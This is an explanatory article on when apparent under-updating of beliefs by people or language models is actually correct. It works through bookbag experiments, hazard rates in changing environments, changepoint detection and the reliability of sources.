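# When an AI system that seems to under-update is correctly modelling a changing environment

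## What does it mean to say that a reasoner under-updates?

To study how people and AI systems revise their beliefs in light of new evidence, researchers usually express a belief as a probability, calculate how far the evidence should move it, and compare that figure with what the person or system reports. A reasoner under-updates if its belief moves less than the calculated amount. Psychologists have found this pattern in people since the early 1960s and call it conservatism. More recently, AI researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

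A small update is often a failure to learn. But every benchmark for how much a reasoner should update depends on assumptions about how the evidence was produced, and when those assumptions are false, an update smaller than the benchmark's may be correct.

### The bookbag task

Much of the research goes back to a game. An experimenter fills two bookbags with poker chips, one with 70 red and 30 blue, the other with 30 red and 70 blue. A random device picks one bag. The experimenter then draws chips from it, putting each back before drawing the next, and the subject estimates the probability that it is the mostly red bag.

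Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability that gives the correct revision, has a convenient form for this problem:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds are the probability for a hypothesis divided by the probability against it, so a probability of 75 percent means odds of 3. The prior odds are the odds before any chip appears, which are 1 here because the two bags were equally likely. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A red chip has probability 0.7 if the bag is mostly red and 0.3 if it is mostly blue, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3. A blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each red chip adds ln(7/3), about 0.85, to the log-odds, and each blue chip subtracts the same amount. The change a chip makes to the log-odds is its log-likelihood ratio.

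Suppose twelve draws produce eight red chips and four blue. The four blues cancel four of the reds, which leaves a shift in the log-odds of 4 ln(7/3), or about 3.39. The odds are then nearly 30 to 1, and the probability is just under 97 percent. Most people intuitively answer around 70 or 80 percent.

The accuracy ratio measures the shortfall by dividing the reasoner's shift in log-odds by the benchmark's shift, so 1 is a full update and anything below 1 is under-updating. A subject who answers 80 percent has moved by ln 4, about 1.39, and scores 0.41. One who answers 70 percent has moved by ln(7/3), the shift that a single red chip would justify, and scores 0.25. The ratio uses log-odds because the same evidence changes a probability less when it is already near 1. A second batch of eight reds and four blues carries as much evidence as the first, yet it moves the correct probability only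 from 0.967 to 0.999. The ratio is unreliable when reds and blues nearly balance, because the benchmark shift is then close to zero and a tiny change in the answer can produce a very large score.

### How conservative people were

The psychologist Ward Edwards ran much of the early work at the University of Michigan. His *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (1965), a final report to the US Air Force, described a version with five students. Each student saw 24 sequences of twenty draws and gave a new estimate after every chip. The students knew which sequences came from 70/30 bags and which came from 60/40 bags. Four of the five were highly consistent, but where Bayes' theorem gave more than 0.999, they tended to give estimates between 0.80 and 0.90. A one-parameter model fitted the answers about as well as their scatter allowed. In this model, the student raises the likelihood ratio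 to a power below one, which is the same as multiplying every log-likelihood ratio by a constant, called the accuracy ratio.

A follow-up in the same report measured that constant for fifteen students working with 70/30 bags and varied how they answered. Five divided 100 washers between two pegs to show their probabilities, five said their odds aloud, and five set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds.

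| Way of answering | Accuracy ratio for the group | Range across the five students | Bag that would have made the answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washers on pegs | about 0.22 (average) | 0.145 to 0.314 | 55/45 |
| Spoken odds | 0.310 | 0.207 to 0.603 | 56/44 |
| Logarithmic pointer | 0.345 | 0.173 to 0.764 | 57/43 |

The groups are small and their results vary widely, so the differences between the rows are less reliable than the finding that all three are low. The 60/40 sessions of this follow-up produced no usable results because most of the students giving odds reported the ratio of red to blue chips seen so far instead of the odds they were asked for.

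*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) is the standard account and reports three experiments. The first varied the prior probabilities, the amount of data and the diagnostic value of each chip (how strongly its colour points to one bag). Conservatism did not depend on the prior and stayed constant as data accumulated, but it was smaller when each chip was less diagnostic. The second experiment paid subjects according to their accuracy. Payment increased learning and reduced the differences between subjects, but the payment rule that brought estimates closest to Bayes' theorem was formally the wrong one and also caused considerable overestimation. In the third experiment, subjects came closest to Bayes' theorem when they estimated odds on a logarithmic scale.

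The 1965 figures show the effect of diagnostic value more clearly. One student answered as if the bag were between 51/49 and 55/45 when it was actually 70/30, and between 50/50 and 55/45 when it was actually 60/40. Each chip moved this student about equally far in both cases. But the benchmark step is 0.85 for the 70/30 bag and 0.41 for the 60/40 bag, so the same step is about twice as large a fraction of the benchmark when the evidence is weaker. Edwards suspected that the student's steps were similar partly because the two kinds of sequence were mixed in random order.

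*Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013), a reissued chapter, summarizes the experiments and estimates that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation warrants, which corresponds to accuracy ratios between 0.2 and 0.5. Researchers disagreed from the start about why people behave this way.

### What the benchmark takes for granted

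The answer of 0.97 is correct only if the bag stays the same throughout, each colour is reported correctly, and the draws are independent given the bag. The last condition means that if you knew which bag it was, the colour of one chip would give you no information about the next. Winkler and Murphy, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, pointed out that evidence outside the laboratory often breaks these conditions. Random shocks may change what is in the bag, the person calling out the colours may be colour-blind or careless, and successive items of news may partly repeat one another. A reasoner who allows for any of these will usually revise less. Winkler and Murphy suggested that laboratory subjects were carrying such allowances over from daily life, a hypothesis with evidence on both sides.

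The third condition matters because a wrong premise can make a correct answer look like severe under-updating. Suppose the experimenter draws only three chips, two red and one blue, and an assistant calls out each one four times. A listener hears eight reds and four blues. The evidence is equivalent to drawing one red chip, so a listener who knows about the repetition should answer exactly 70 percent. An evaluator who mistook the twelve calls for twelve draws would compute 97 percent, score the listener at 0.25 and record severe under-updating.

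Experimenters can have this problem in their own designs. In another of the 1965 studies, students watched a series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and set an interval that they were 90 or 50 percent sure contained the distribution's mean. In seven of ten cases, the intervals narrowed too slowly as the numbers came in. Edwards and a colleague counted this as conservatism, but they conceded that the students had no reason to believe the numbers came from a stationary process, one whose mean does not change.

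### Where the reasoner started

The benchmark also needs a prior. Suppose a subject has good reason to think, before any draw, that the bag is 90 percent likely to be the mostly blue one. The prior log-odds for the mostly red bag are then −2.20. Eight reds and four blues add the full 3.39, so the subject ends at 1.19, a probability of about 0.77. The subject has updated fully, but an evaluator who assumed even starting odds and saw only the final answer would report an accuracy ratio of 0.35. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* explains that a weak inference from a single piece of evidence could reflect either conservative updating or a stronger prior than the evaluator assumed, and that no mathematics can separate the two. The Michigan experimenters dealt with this by settling the prior in advance. If a student's opening estimate differed from the known share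 of each type of bag, they explained why the share was the better figure.

With two bags, a prior sets the starting point and leaves the size of the correct shift in log-odds alone. The situation changes when the unknown is a rate, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, because a prior about a rate can be loose or firm. Its firmness is the belief weight, the number of new observations that the existing belief is worth. For a common family of priors the correct estimate just pools imaginary flips with real ones:

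estimate = (prior heads + observed heads) / (prior flips + observed flips)

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted the bookbag idea to language models and used a coin of unknown bias as one of their tasks. Their benchmark is (1 + heads) / (2 + flips). It follows from a uniform prior, on which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset, and it has a belief weight of only 2. Someone who has handled ordinary coins might reasonably begin with a belief worth 100 flips, 50 of them heads. The two part company at once if the coin then lands heads 80 percent of the time:

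| Real flips | Heads | Estimate from the uniform prior | Estimate from the firm prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

After ten flips, the firm believer has hardly changed their estimate and looks badly conservative against the uniform benchmark. By a thousand flips the gap has nearly closed, because the real flips now far outnumber the 100 imaginary ones. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, traced most of language models' departures from Bayesian updating to poorly set priors of this kind, and found that the departures shrank once the models had seen enough flips.

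A hidden prior can therefore be recognised because its effect fades with data. In the two-bag task, a mistaken starting point adds a fixed error to the log-odds, which matters less as the benchmark shift grows. The conservatism that Phillips and Edwards measured stayed constant instead, so a hidden prior is unlikely to explain their result.

### Reading a belief from a language model

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows what the reasoner believes. Reporting beliefs with washers, spoken odds or a pointer gave different accuracy ratios for the same kind of bag. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, took such differences as a warning against treating any number a subject gives as their true belief. He cited the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had called the measurement of beliefs "almost certainly an ambiguous process". Du Charme's own subjects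 revised their odds correctly within a limited range around the starting odds and revised them too little only outside that range.

An evaluator can measure a language model's beliefs in three main ways. The first uses token probabilities. A model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, so an evaluator can ask a multiple-choice question and read the probabilities of the letters A and B. Samanta and colleagues do this, rotating the options through the positions because models tend to favour some positions. In the coin task, they ask the model to predict the next flip and take the probability of heads as its estimate of the bias. As they acknowledge, this measures the centre of the belief but not how firm it is. A model could give 0.5 because it has a firm prior that the coin is fair or because it has no information about the coin, and it should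 respond very differently to the next ten flips in each case.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) averages the probabilities of the tokens in a model's answer. That average reflects how certain the model was of the sequence it produced, which can differ from the probability of the event it was forecasting.

The second instrument, also used in the same study, is to have models rate likelihood from 1 to 10. This is simple and makes it easy to compare models with human forecasters. But a ten-point scale cannot separate 0.97 from 0.999, which are about as far apart in log-odds as 0.5 and 0.97.

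The third is to watch what the model chooses. In a study of consumer demand, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the choice probabilities a model stated differed markedly from those implied by its token probabilities when it chose. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a stated probability captures everything the model is acting on. If it does, the model's action should add no information about the true outcome beyond that probability. The test fits one predictor of the outcome to the stated probability alone and another to the probability and the action together. If the second predicts better, the model acted on something its stated probability didn't capture.

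The evidence on how far to trust the probabilities that models state is mixed, partly because studies use different methods. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found stated confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence, and a study in which models stated near-maximal confidence whether they were right or wrong. If a model's stated confidence is always near the maximum, the model would seem to under-update whatever it had done with the evidence. Earlier comparisons of the two measures had conflicting results, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one does better can depend on how the comparison is made, even for identical answers. There is more reason to trust the probabilities stated by the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's belief from a large number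 of responses, then checked how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability could recover. The best models recovered over 90 percent, and weak models much less. An accuracy ratio computed from a small model's stated probabilities may therefore reflect the way its beliefs were measured as much as the way it updated them.

### Responsiveness, calibration and accuracy

Despite its name, the accuracy ratio measures responsiveness to evidence, not accuracy or calibration. A reasoner is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the statements it rates at 70 percent are true. In the bookbag task, a reasoner that ignores every chip and always answers 50 percent has an accuracy ratio of zero, yet it is perfectly calibrated because the random device picks the mostly red bag half the time.

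The subject who says 75 percent after eight reds and four blues favours the correct bag exactly as often as Bayes' theorem does, so a test that scored only the choice of bag would not detect the under-updating. The subject is still poorly calibrated, because the mostly red bag is the right one in about 97 of 100 such cases. In the other three, the chips favour the wrong bag, and the subject's 75 percent is closer to the truth than the benchmark's 97. Samanta and colleagues note that, on their own error measure, even a perfect Bayesian will miss the true value early in a run of evidence. An evaluator who knows only how a case turned out cannot tell whether the reasoner updated enough.

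## How far should a belief move when the world may have changed?

In the bookbag task, the experimenter draws every chip from the same bag. Suppose an assistant sits behind a screen with both bags and, before every draw after the first, swaps the bag in use for the other one with probability 0.1. This probability is called the hazard rate, H. A listener hears the colour of each chip and knows H, but isn't told when a swap happens, and has to judge which bag is in use now. After a long run of red chips, the listener should be much less confident than if the bag never changed, and should change their mind much sooner once blue chips appear.

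### The two-state rule

Let p be the listener's probability, after the latest chip, that the mostly red bag is in use. That bag can be in use at the next draw in two ways. Either it was in use already and the assistant left it there, which has probability p(1 − H), or the other bag was in use and the assistant swapped it, which has probability (1 − p)H. The belief that the listener carries over to the next draw is the sum:

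carried-over probability = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)H

The listener then applies Bayes' theorem to the new chip, using the carried-over probability as the prior. Winkler (1973), in *A Bayesian Approach to Nonstationary Processes*, alternated the same two steps for changing quantities in general, revising the belief with each period's data and then adjusting it for any change that might happen before the next period. He thought many, perhaps most, real processes needed this treatment, and gave the example of a factory whose share of defective items drifts even over short periods.

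With the 70/30 bags and H = 0.1, a first red chip takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.70, just as it would with a fixed bag. The carried-over probability is then 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.66, which is odds of 1.94. A second red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, giving 4.53, or a probability of 0.82. With a fixed bag, it would be 0.84. The gap widens from there:

| Chips so far | Probability of the mostly red bag, H = 0.1 | Same, fixed bag |
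|---|---|---|
| 1 red | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 reds | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 3 reds | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 4 reds | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 10 reds | 0.92 | 0.9998 |
| 10 reds, then 1 blue | 0.69 | 0.9995 |
| 10 reds, then 2 blues | 0.45 | 0.999 |
| 10 reds, then 3 blues | 0.27 | 0.997 |

The belief levels off at about 0.924, however many more red chips the listener hears about. The possibility of a swap then lowers it to 0.84 before each draw, and another red chip only brings it back to 0.924.

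Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, rewrote the rule in log-odds, which makes it easier to compare with the ordinary addition of evidence. If L is the log-odds after the previous chip, then

new L = ψ(L) + log-likelihood ratio of the new chip

where

ψ(L) = ln[ ((1 − H)e^L + H) / (He^L + (1 − H)) ]

The function ψ is the carrying-over step. If H is 0, it leaves L unchanged and evidence simply adds up. If H is 0.5, it returns zero whatever L was, so only the latest chip counts. For rates in between, its effect depends on how confident the listener already is. Near even odds, ψ(L) is approximately (1 − 2H)L, so with H = 0.1 the listener keeps about 80 percent of a weak belief. For a strong belief, ψ flattens out and can never exceed

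ln((1 − H)/H)

which is 2.20 when H = 0.1, a probability of 0.9. This limit follows from the set-up: however sure the listener was about the bag a moment ago, there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant has since swapped it.

The limit applies to the carried-over belief, and a new chip can push the listener past it. Where the belief settles depends on the strength of the evidence as well as on H. It settles at 0.924 with 70/30 bags and at 0.986 with 90/10 bags. Either way there is a ceiling. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) points out that in a fixed world, by contrast, certainty grows without bound.

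### How this looks to an evaluator who assumes a fixed bag

An evaluator who does not know about the assistant will record under-updating. The listener's accuracy ratio is 1 after one red chip, 0.89 after two, 0.56 after five and about 0.30 after ten. The last figure is within the range that Edwards reported for people, but the listener has made no error. The steady fall helps distinguish the listener from a reasoner who shrinks every log-likelihood ratio by the same fraction, whose accuracy ratio would not fall. The ratios of Phillips and Edwards's subjects did not fall this way either, though their sequences mixed the colours.

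The order of the draws also matters if the bag can change. With a fixed bag, eight reds and four blues give 0.97 in any order. With H = 0.1, the answer is 0.92 if the four blues come first and 0.16 if they come last. In the second case, the evaluator would compute a negative accuracy ratio and conclude that the listener had moved in the wrong direction.

The response to contrary evidence most clearly distinguishes an allowance for change from a failure to learn. When the belief has levelled off, the carrying-over step removes the same 0.85 of log-odds that a red chip adds. If a blue chip arrives instead, it removes a further 0.85, making the total drop 1.69, twice the drop under the fixed-bag benchmark. Judged against that benchmark, the same listener under-updates on the tenth red chip and over-updates on the first blue one, but both updates are correct for a bag that may have changed.

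The same is true for any hazard rate above zero. The carrying-over step moves the belief toward 50 percent or past it, and evidence against the current belief pushes in the same direction, so the total movement is always larger than the benchmark for a fixed world. Allowing for change therefore cannot explain why a system moves less than that benchmark after contrary evidence. It also cannot explain a weak response to the first piece of evidence when the belief starts at even odds, because there is no earlier evidence to discount. These small updates would need some other justification, such as doubt about the source.

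The evaluator also has to fix the moment that the question is about. If the draws stop but the swaps go on, the listener's belief should drift back toward 50 percent with no new evidence at all. After k further chances of a swap, it is

0.5 + (p − 0.5)(1 − 2H)^k

Starting from 0.92, this gives 0.84 after one step, 0.64 after five and 0.55 after ten. The probability for the bag in use at the last draw is still 0.92. Someone who last checked a changeable fact long ago should be less confident about it now than when they checked.

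### When the assumed hazard rate is wrong

All of this is sensible only if the hazard rate the listener assumes is close to the real one. The table shows how four listeners would respond to a run of red chips followed by blue ones. The listener who assumes a fixed bag sees ten reds first, and the others see enough reds for their belief to level off.

| Assumed hazard rate | Belief after the reds | After one blue | After two blues | Blues in a row needed to fall below 50 percent |
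|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9998 and still rising | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.992 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.924 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 1 |

Suppose the true rate is 0.1. The listener who assumes 0.3 discards earlier evidence too quickly. Their carried-over odds can never exceed 7/3, which a single chip of the other colour cancels, so they always favour the bag that matches the latest chip and are right 70 percent of the time. A listener who assumes the correct rate is right about 74 percent of the time in the long run. The difference is small because the bags change too often for anyone to do very well. If the assistant stopped swapping, the listener who assumes 0.3 would still be right only 70 percent of the time, while one who assumed a fixed bag would eventually be right almost every time.

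The listener who assumes 0.01 updates too slowly. They need five blue chips in a row to change their mind, and usually more draws than that, because three in ten chips from the mostly blue bag are red. A bag stays in use for only ten draws on average, so this listener will often spend much of that time confidently favouring the wrong bag. A listener who assumes the bag never changes does even worse, and the problem grows with time. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* finds that a reasoner who weights all evidence equally eventually becomes less accurate in a changing world, because evidence about earlier states outweighs evidence about the present one.

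Barendregt, Josić and Kilpatrick (2019), in *Analyzing dynamic decision-making models using Chapman-Kolmogorov equations*, found the same pair of errors in a continuous version of the problem. Observers who assume too high a rate of change reach a lower maximum accuracy in quiet periods, and those who assume too low a rate recover more slowly after a change. They also found that the assumed rate matters most when the evidence is of intermediate strength, because every observer is near chance with very weak evidence and nearly always right with very strong evidence. An evaluator trying to infer a system's assumed rate should therefore use evidence of intermediate strength.

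People also tend to be less accurate when they behave as if the world changes more or less often than it does. In *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, participants behaved as if the hazard rate were 0.115 in one condition and 0.191 in another. Accuracy was higher in the 0.115 condition when the true rate was 0.083, but lower when it was 0.167.

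Outside a laboratory, a reasoner has to learn the hazard rate from the same observations it uses to estimate the current state. Two reasoners with different histories can therefore disagree about how far to move on the same evidence without either making a mistake. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) derives the ideal way to learn the rate and shows that the observer must track more and more quantities as observations come in, so real reasoners probably use something simpler.

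### Discounting old evidence

A simpler way to allow for change is to weaken the old belief by a fixed proportion before each update. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) fits such a method to the behaviour of language models. The method raises the old probability distribution to a power γ between 0 and 1, rescales it to sum to one, and then applies Bayes' theorem to the new evidence. A discount factor (γ) of 1 gives ordinary updating with perfect memory, and a factor near 0 leaves almost nothing but the latest observation.

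For the two bags, raising the probabilities to the power γ multiplies the log-odds by γ. A factor of about 0.66 comes close to the exact rule for H = 0.1. The belief levels off at 0.92, then falls to 0.69 after one blue chip and 0.42 after two. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015) reports that a well-chosen discount of this kind is nearly as accurate as the exact rule. But the factor has to suit the strength of the evidence. With 90/10 bags, the same 0.66 lets the belief climb to 0.998, well above the correct 0.986, because simple discounting sets no fixed limit on how much confidence the reasoner carries over to the next chip.

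The discount factor is easiest to interpret when the unknown is a rate, such as a coin's bias. The effective memory is then

1 / (1 − γ)

observations, a formula that engineers use to set the speed of adaptive filters, as *Robust adaptive filtering using recursive weighted least squares* describes. A factor of 0.9 gives a memory of ten flips and a factor of 0.99 a memory of a hundred. *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) explains the arithmetic in terms of belief weight. With a factor of 0.9, the old belief enters each update worth nine observations, the new observation adds one, and discounting then cuts the total of ten back to nine. The belief weight never grows, so every flip moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward its own outcome. If the coin were fixed, a reasoner who started from a uniform prior would have a belief weight of 100 after 98 flips,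 and the next flip would move the estimate by only about a hundredth of the gap.

So for a rate, allowing for change eventually makes updates larger than the fixed-world benchmark, even when the new data agree with the recent trend. In the bookbag results, allowing for change limited how far the belief moved. Both effects come from giving old evidence less weight relative to new. Confidence about which bag is in use comes from adding up evidence, so it stays low if the old evidence keeps losing weight. An estimate of a rate is an average, so each new observation moves it further when the old ones count for less. The possibility of change therefore doesn't justify a system's estimate of a drifting rate barely responding to new data.

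### Detecting an abrupt change

Discounting old data at a constant rate suits gradual change. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a slowly rising mean temperature with a price shock after a major news event. A reasoner would do better to drop old data quickly after a shock and keep all of it in quiet times.

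Bayesian changepoint detection decides how far to move a belief by estimating when the last change happened. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) uses the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. Its algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length and, for each one, a separate estimate based only on the observations from that run. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability that its estimate gave to the observation. It then splits each result using H, the assumed probability of a change at each step. A share 1 − H goes to the same run, now one observation longer, and the remaining share, H, goes to a new run of length zero. The algorithm rescales the probabilities to sum to one, then predicts the next observation by averaging the separate predictions, weighted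 by the probability of each run length.

The two-bag problem is simpler because a swap always brings in the other, known bag. In Adams and MacKay's model, the new value is independent of the old one, so after a change the reasoner returns to the original prior, and the weight of its belief drops to the weight of that prior.

Take a coin that has landed heads 18 times in 20 flips, and a reasoner who starts from a uniform prior and is sure that nothing has changed so far. There is now a 1 percent chance that somebody has replaced the coin with another of unknown bias. The coin then lands tails several times in a row. Leaving aside the small chance of a second replacement during the tails, the beliefs run as follows:

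| Tails in a row | Probability that the coin is new | Estimated chance of heads | Same, if the coin could not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

The first tail has little effect, because an old coin that favours heads will still sometimes land tails. By the fourth, it is more likely that the coin has been replaced, and the estimate is falling fast. An evaluator might think the reasoner unresponsive after seeing only its reaction to the first tail, or erratic after seeing only its reaction to the fourth. But from the first tail on, the estimate is lower than it would be for a coin that could not change, which agrees with the result for the bags.

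Adams and MacKay assumed a constant hazard rate of 1/λ, where λ is the average number of observations between changes, and tried the method on three sets of real data. They set λ to 250, a hazard rate of 0.004, for 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well. The estimated run length fell to zero at points matching the abrupt shifts between layers of rock, and the predictions became less certain immediately after each shift, when the algorithm had few relevant observations. They also applied the method to daily returns on the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975 and to the dates of coal-mine explosions between 1851 and 1962.

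### Volatility and noise

Surprising data can mean that the world has changed, but they can also mean that the observations are unreliable. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that drifts, keeps the two apart. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, write its update as

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (observation − old estimate)

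gain = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here w is the variance of the current belief, which measures how uncertain the reasoner is. The volatility v is the variance of the quantity's drift between observations, and s is the variance of the noise in each observation. The gain is the fraction of the gap that the reasoner should close. Higher volatility raises the gain because an old estimate is less reliable if the quantity has moved since. More noise lowers the gain because the new observation is less informative.

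After enough observations the gain settles at a value that depends only on the ratio of v to s. For the variances that Piray and Daw used in their simulations, the formula gives:

| | Low volatility (v = 0.5) | High volatility (v = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Low noise (s = 1) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| High noise (s = 3) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Closing a third of the gap is the correct update in the noisy, slow-moving environment but less than half the correct update in the quiet, fast-moving one. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the size of the update alone whether a reasoner is under-updating.

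A reasoner who has to learn v and s from experience can confuse them, because both make outcomes more variable. If it were in the environment at the bottom left of the table but mistook the noise for volatility and behaved as if it were in the one at the top right, it would use a gain of 0.69 where 0.33 is correct and overreact to noise. The reverse mistake would make it update too slowly. The reasoner can tell the two apart by how successive outcomes are related. Volatility makes neighbouring outcomes more alike, because drift carries over from one observation to the next, while independent noise makes them less alike. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) proves that volatility also raises the value of a fresh observation and noise lowers it, although both leave the reasoner more uncertain.

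A source that sometimes misreports adds this kind of noise. Doubting the source can therefore justify a weak response to contrary evidence, but allowing for change in the world cannot.

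## How far should a belief move when sources may be wrong or may repeat each other?

Now suppose the assistant behind the screen keeps the same bag throughout but sometimes calls out the wrong colour. The listener never sees a chip. The assistant names the right colour with probability q, the source's reliability, and otherwise names the other one.

### What one report is worth

Let p be the share of the main colour in each bag, so that p = 0.7 for the 70/30 bags. A call of "red" can come from a red chip named correctly or a blue chip named wrongly. If the bag is mostly red, the probability of hearing "red" is

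pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

If the bag is mostly blue, it is

(1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = p − q(2p − 1)

The log-likelihood ratio of the report is therefore

ln[ ((1 − p) + q(2p − 1)) / (p − q(2p − 1)) ]

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula as a benchmark for how far language models should trust a report. At q = 1, the report is as good as seeing the chip. At q = 0.5, it carries no information because "red" is equally likely from either bag. Below 0.5, a report of "red" should move the listener toward the bag with fewer red chips. With 70/30 bags and q = 0.8, the probabilities of hearing "red" are 0.62 and 0.38, so the report shifts the log-odds by 0.49 instead of 0.85.

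The loss is larger when the underlying evidence is stronger:

| Bags | Seeing the chip | Report, q = 0.99 | Report, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 1.05 |
| 99/1 | 4.60 | 3.90 | 1.35 |
| All one colour | no limit | 4.60 | 1.39 |

The last row gives the most that a report can ever be worth, which is

ln(q/(1 − q))

If a source is right with probability q, the probability that it reports "red" when the draw comes from the mostly red bag is a weighted average of q and 1 − q, so it cannot exceed q. When the draw comes from the mostly blue bag, that probability cannot fall below 1 − q. A listener who starts at even odds can therefore be at most 80 percent sure which bag was used after one report from an 80 percent reliable source, even if seeing the draw directly would settle the question.

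A little doubt about the source weakens one strong piece of evidence far more than many weak ones. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, compares one strong item with ten independent weak items that together carry the same weight. Suppose the strong item has a likelihood ratio of ten billion and each weak item has a ratio of 10. If every report has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the strong item's ratio drops to 99, while the weak items' combined ratio is still almost four billion.

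A single figure for reliability also works only if the assistant misreports both colours equally often. An assistant might name every red chip correctly but call one in five blue chips red. Then "red" is worth 0.55, but "blue" is still worth the full 0.85, because the assistant says "blue" only when the chip is blue.

### Occasional errors and a broken source

If the assistant's mistakes are independent of one another, every call loses the same fraction of its evidential weight. At q = 0.8 with 70/30 bags, the listener's accuracy ratio is 0.58 after one call or a hundred, and calls of "blue" and "red" are discounted equally. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, simulated a listener who puts the source's reliability at 60 percent. The formula gives that listener a constant ratio of 0.19 for 70/30 bags and 0.20 for 60/40 bags. Corner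 and colleagues propose this kind of doubt as an explanation for conservatism in laboratory experiments.

But 80 percent reliability can also describe doubt about the source as a whole. The listener may think it 60 percent likely that the assistant is perfect and 40 percent likely that it is calling out colours at random. The first call is equally strong evidence in both cases. After ten reds, the likelihood ratio is 134 if errors are independent and 44 if the doubt is about the whole source. The second ratio is lower because more calls average out independent errors but not a fault that affects every call.

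The result is stranger if the suspected fault would itself produce agreement. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the assistant says "red" whatever comes out of the bag, and otherwise makes no mistakes. After n reds in a row the likelihood ratio is

(0.95 × 0.7^n + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.3^n + 0.05)

| Reds in a row | Ratio if the source is certainly sound | Ratio with the 5 percent doubt | Probability of the mostly red bag | Probability that the source always says "red" |
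|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 5.0 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 69 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 4,784 | 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 23 million | 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Even the mostly red bag produces ten reds in a row less than 3 percent of the time, whereas the faulty source reports red every time. As the run gets longer, the fault becomes the better explanation, and a faulty source's reports carry no information about the bag.

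A single call of "blue" removes the doubt about the source, since a source that always says "red" could not have made it. After nine reds, the listener thinks the mostly red bag is 64 percent likely. If the tenth call is "blue", that rises to 99.9 percent, even though a blue chip is evidence for the other bag. An evaluator who assumed the source was reliable would record this as a large update in the wrong direction.

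*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses several cases in which further agreement eventually lowers confidence because the results may share a fault. In one, a laboratory tests the clay of a Roman pot to find out whether it was made in Britain or Italy. The test is wrong 30 percent of the time, and 1 percent of pots come from workshops whose process makes the test positive 90 percent of the time regardless of origin. Confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95 percent after five positive tests, then falls back towards 50. In another case, witnesses at a police line-up pick out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time, but one line-up in a hundred is so biased that 90 percent of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. Confidence in guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches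 95 percent. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. A capital case usually had 23 judges, and in the line-up model, guilt is barely more likely than chance when that many witnesses all agree. The judges talked to one another, so the researchers do not expect their exact curves to hold for the court.

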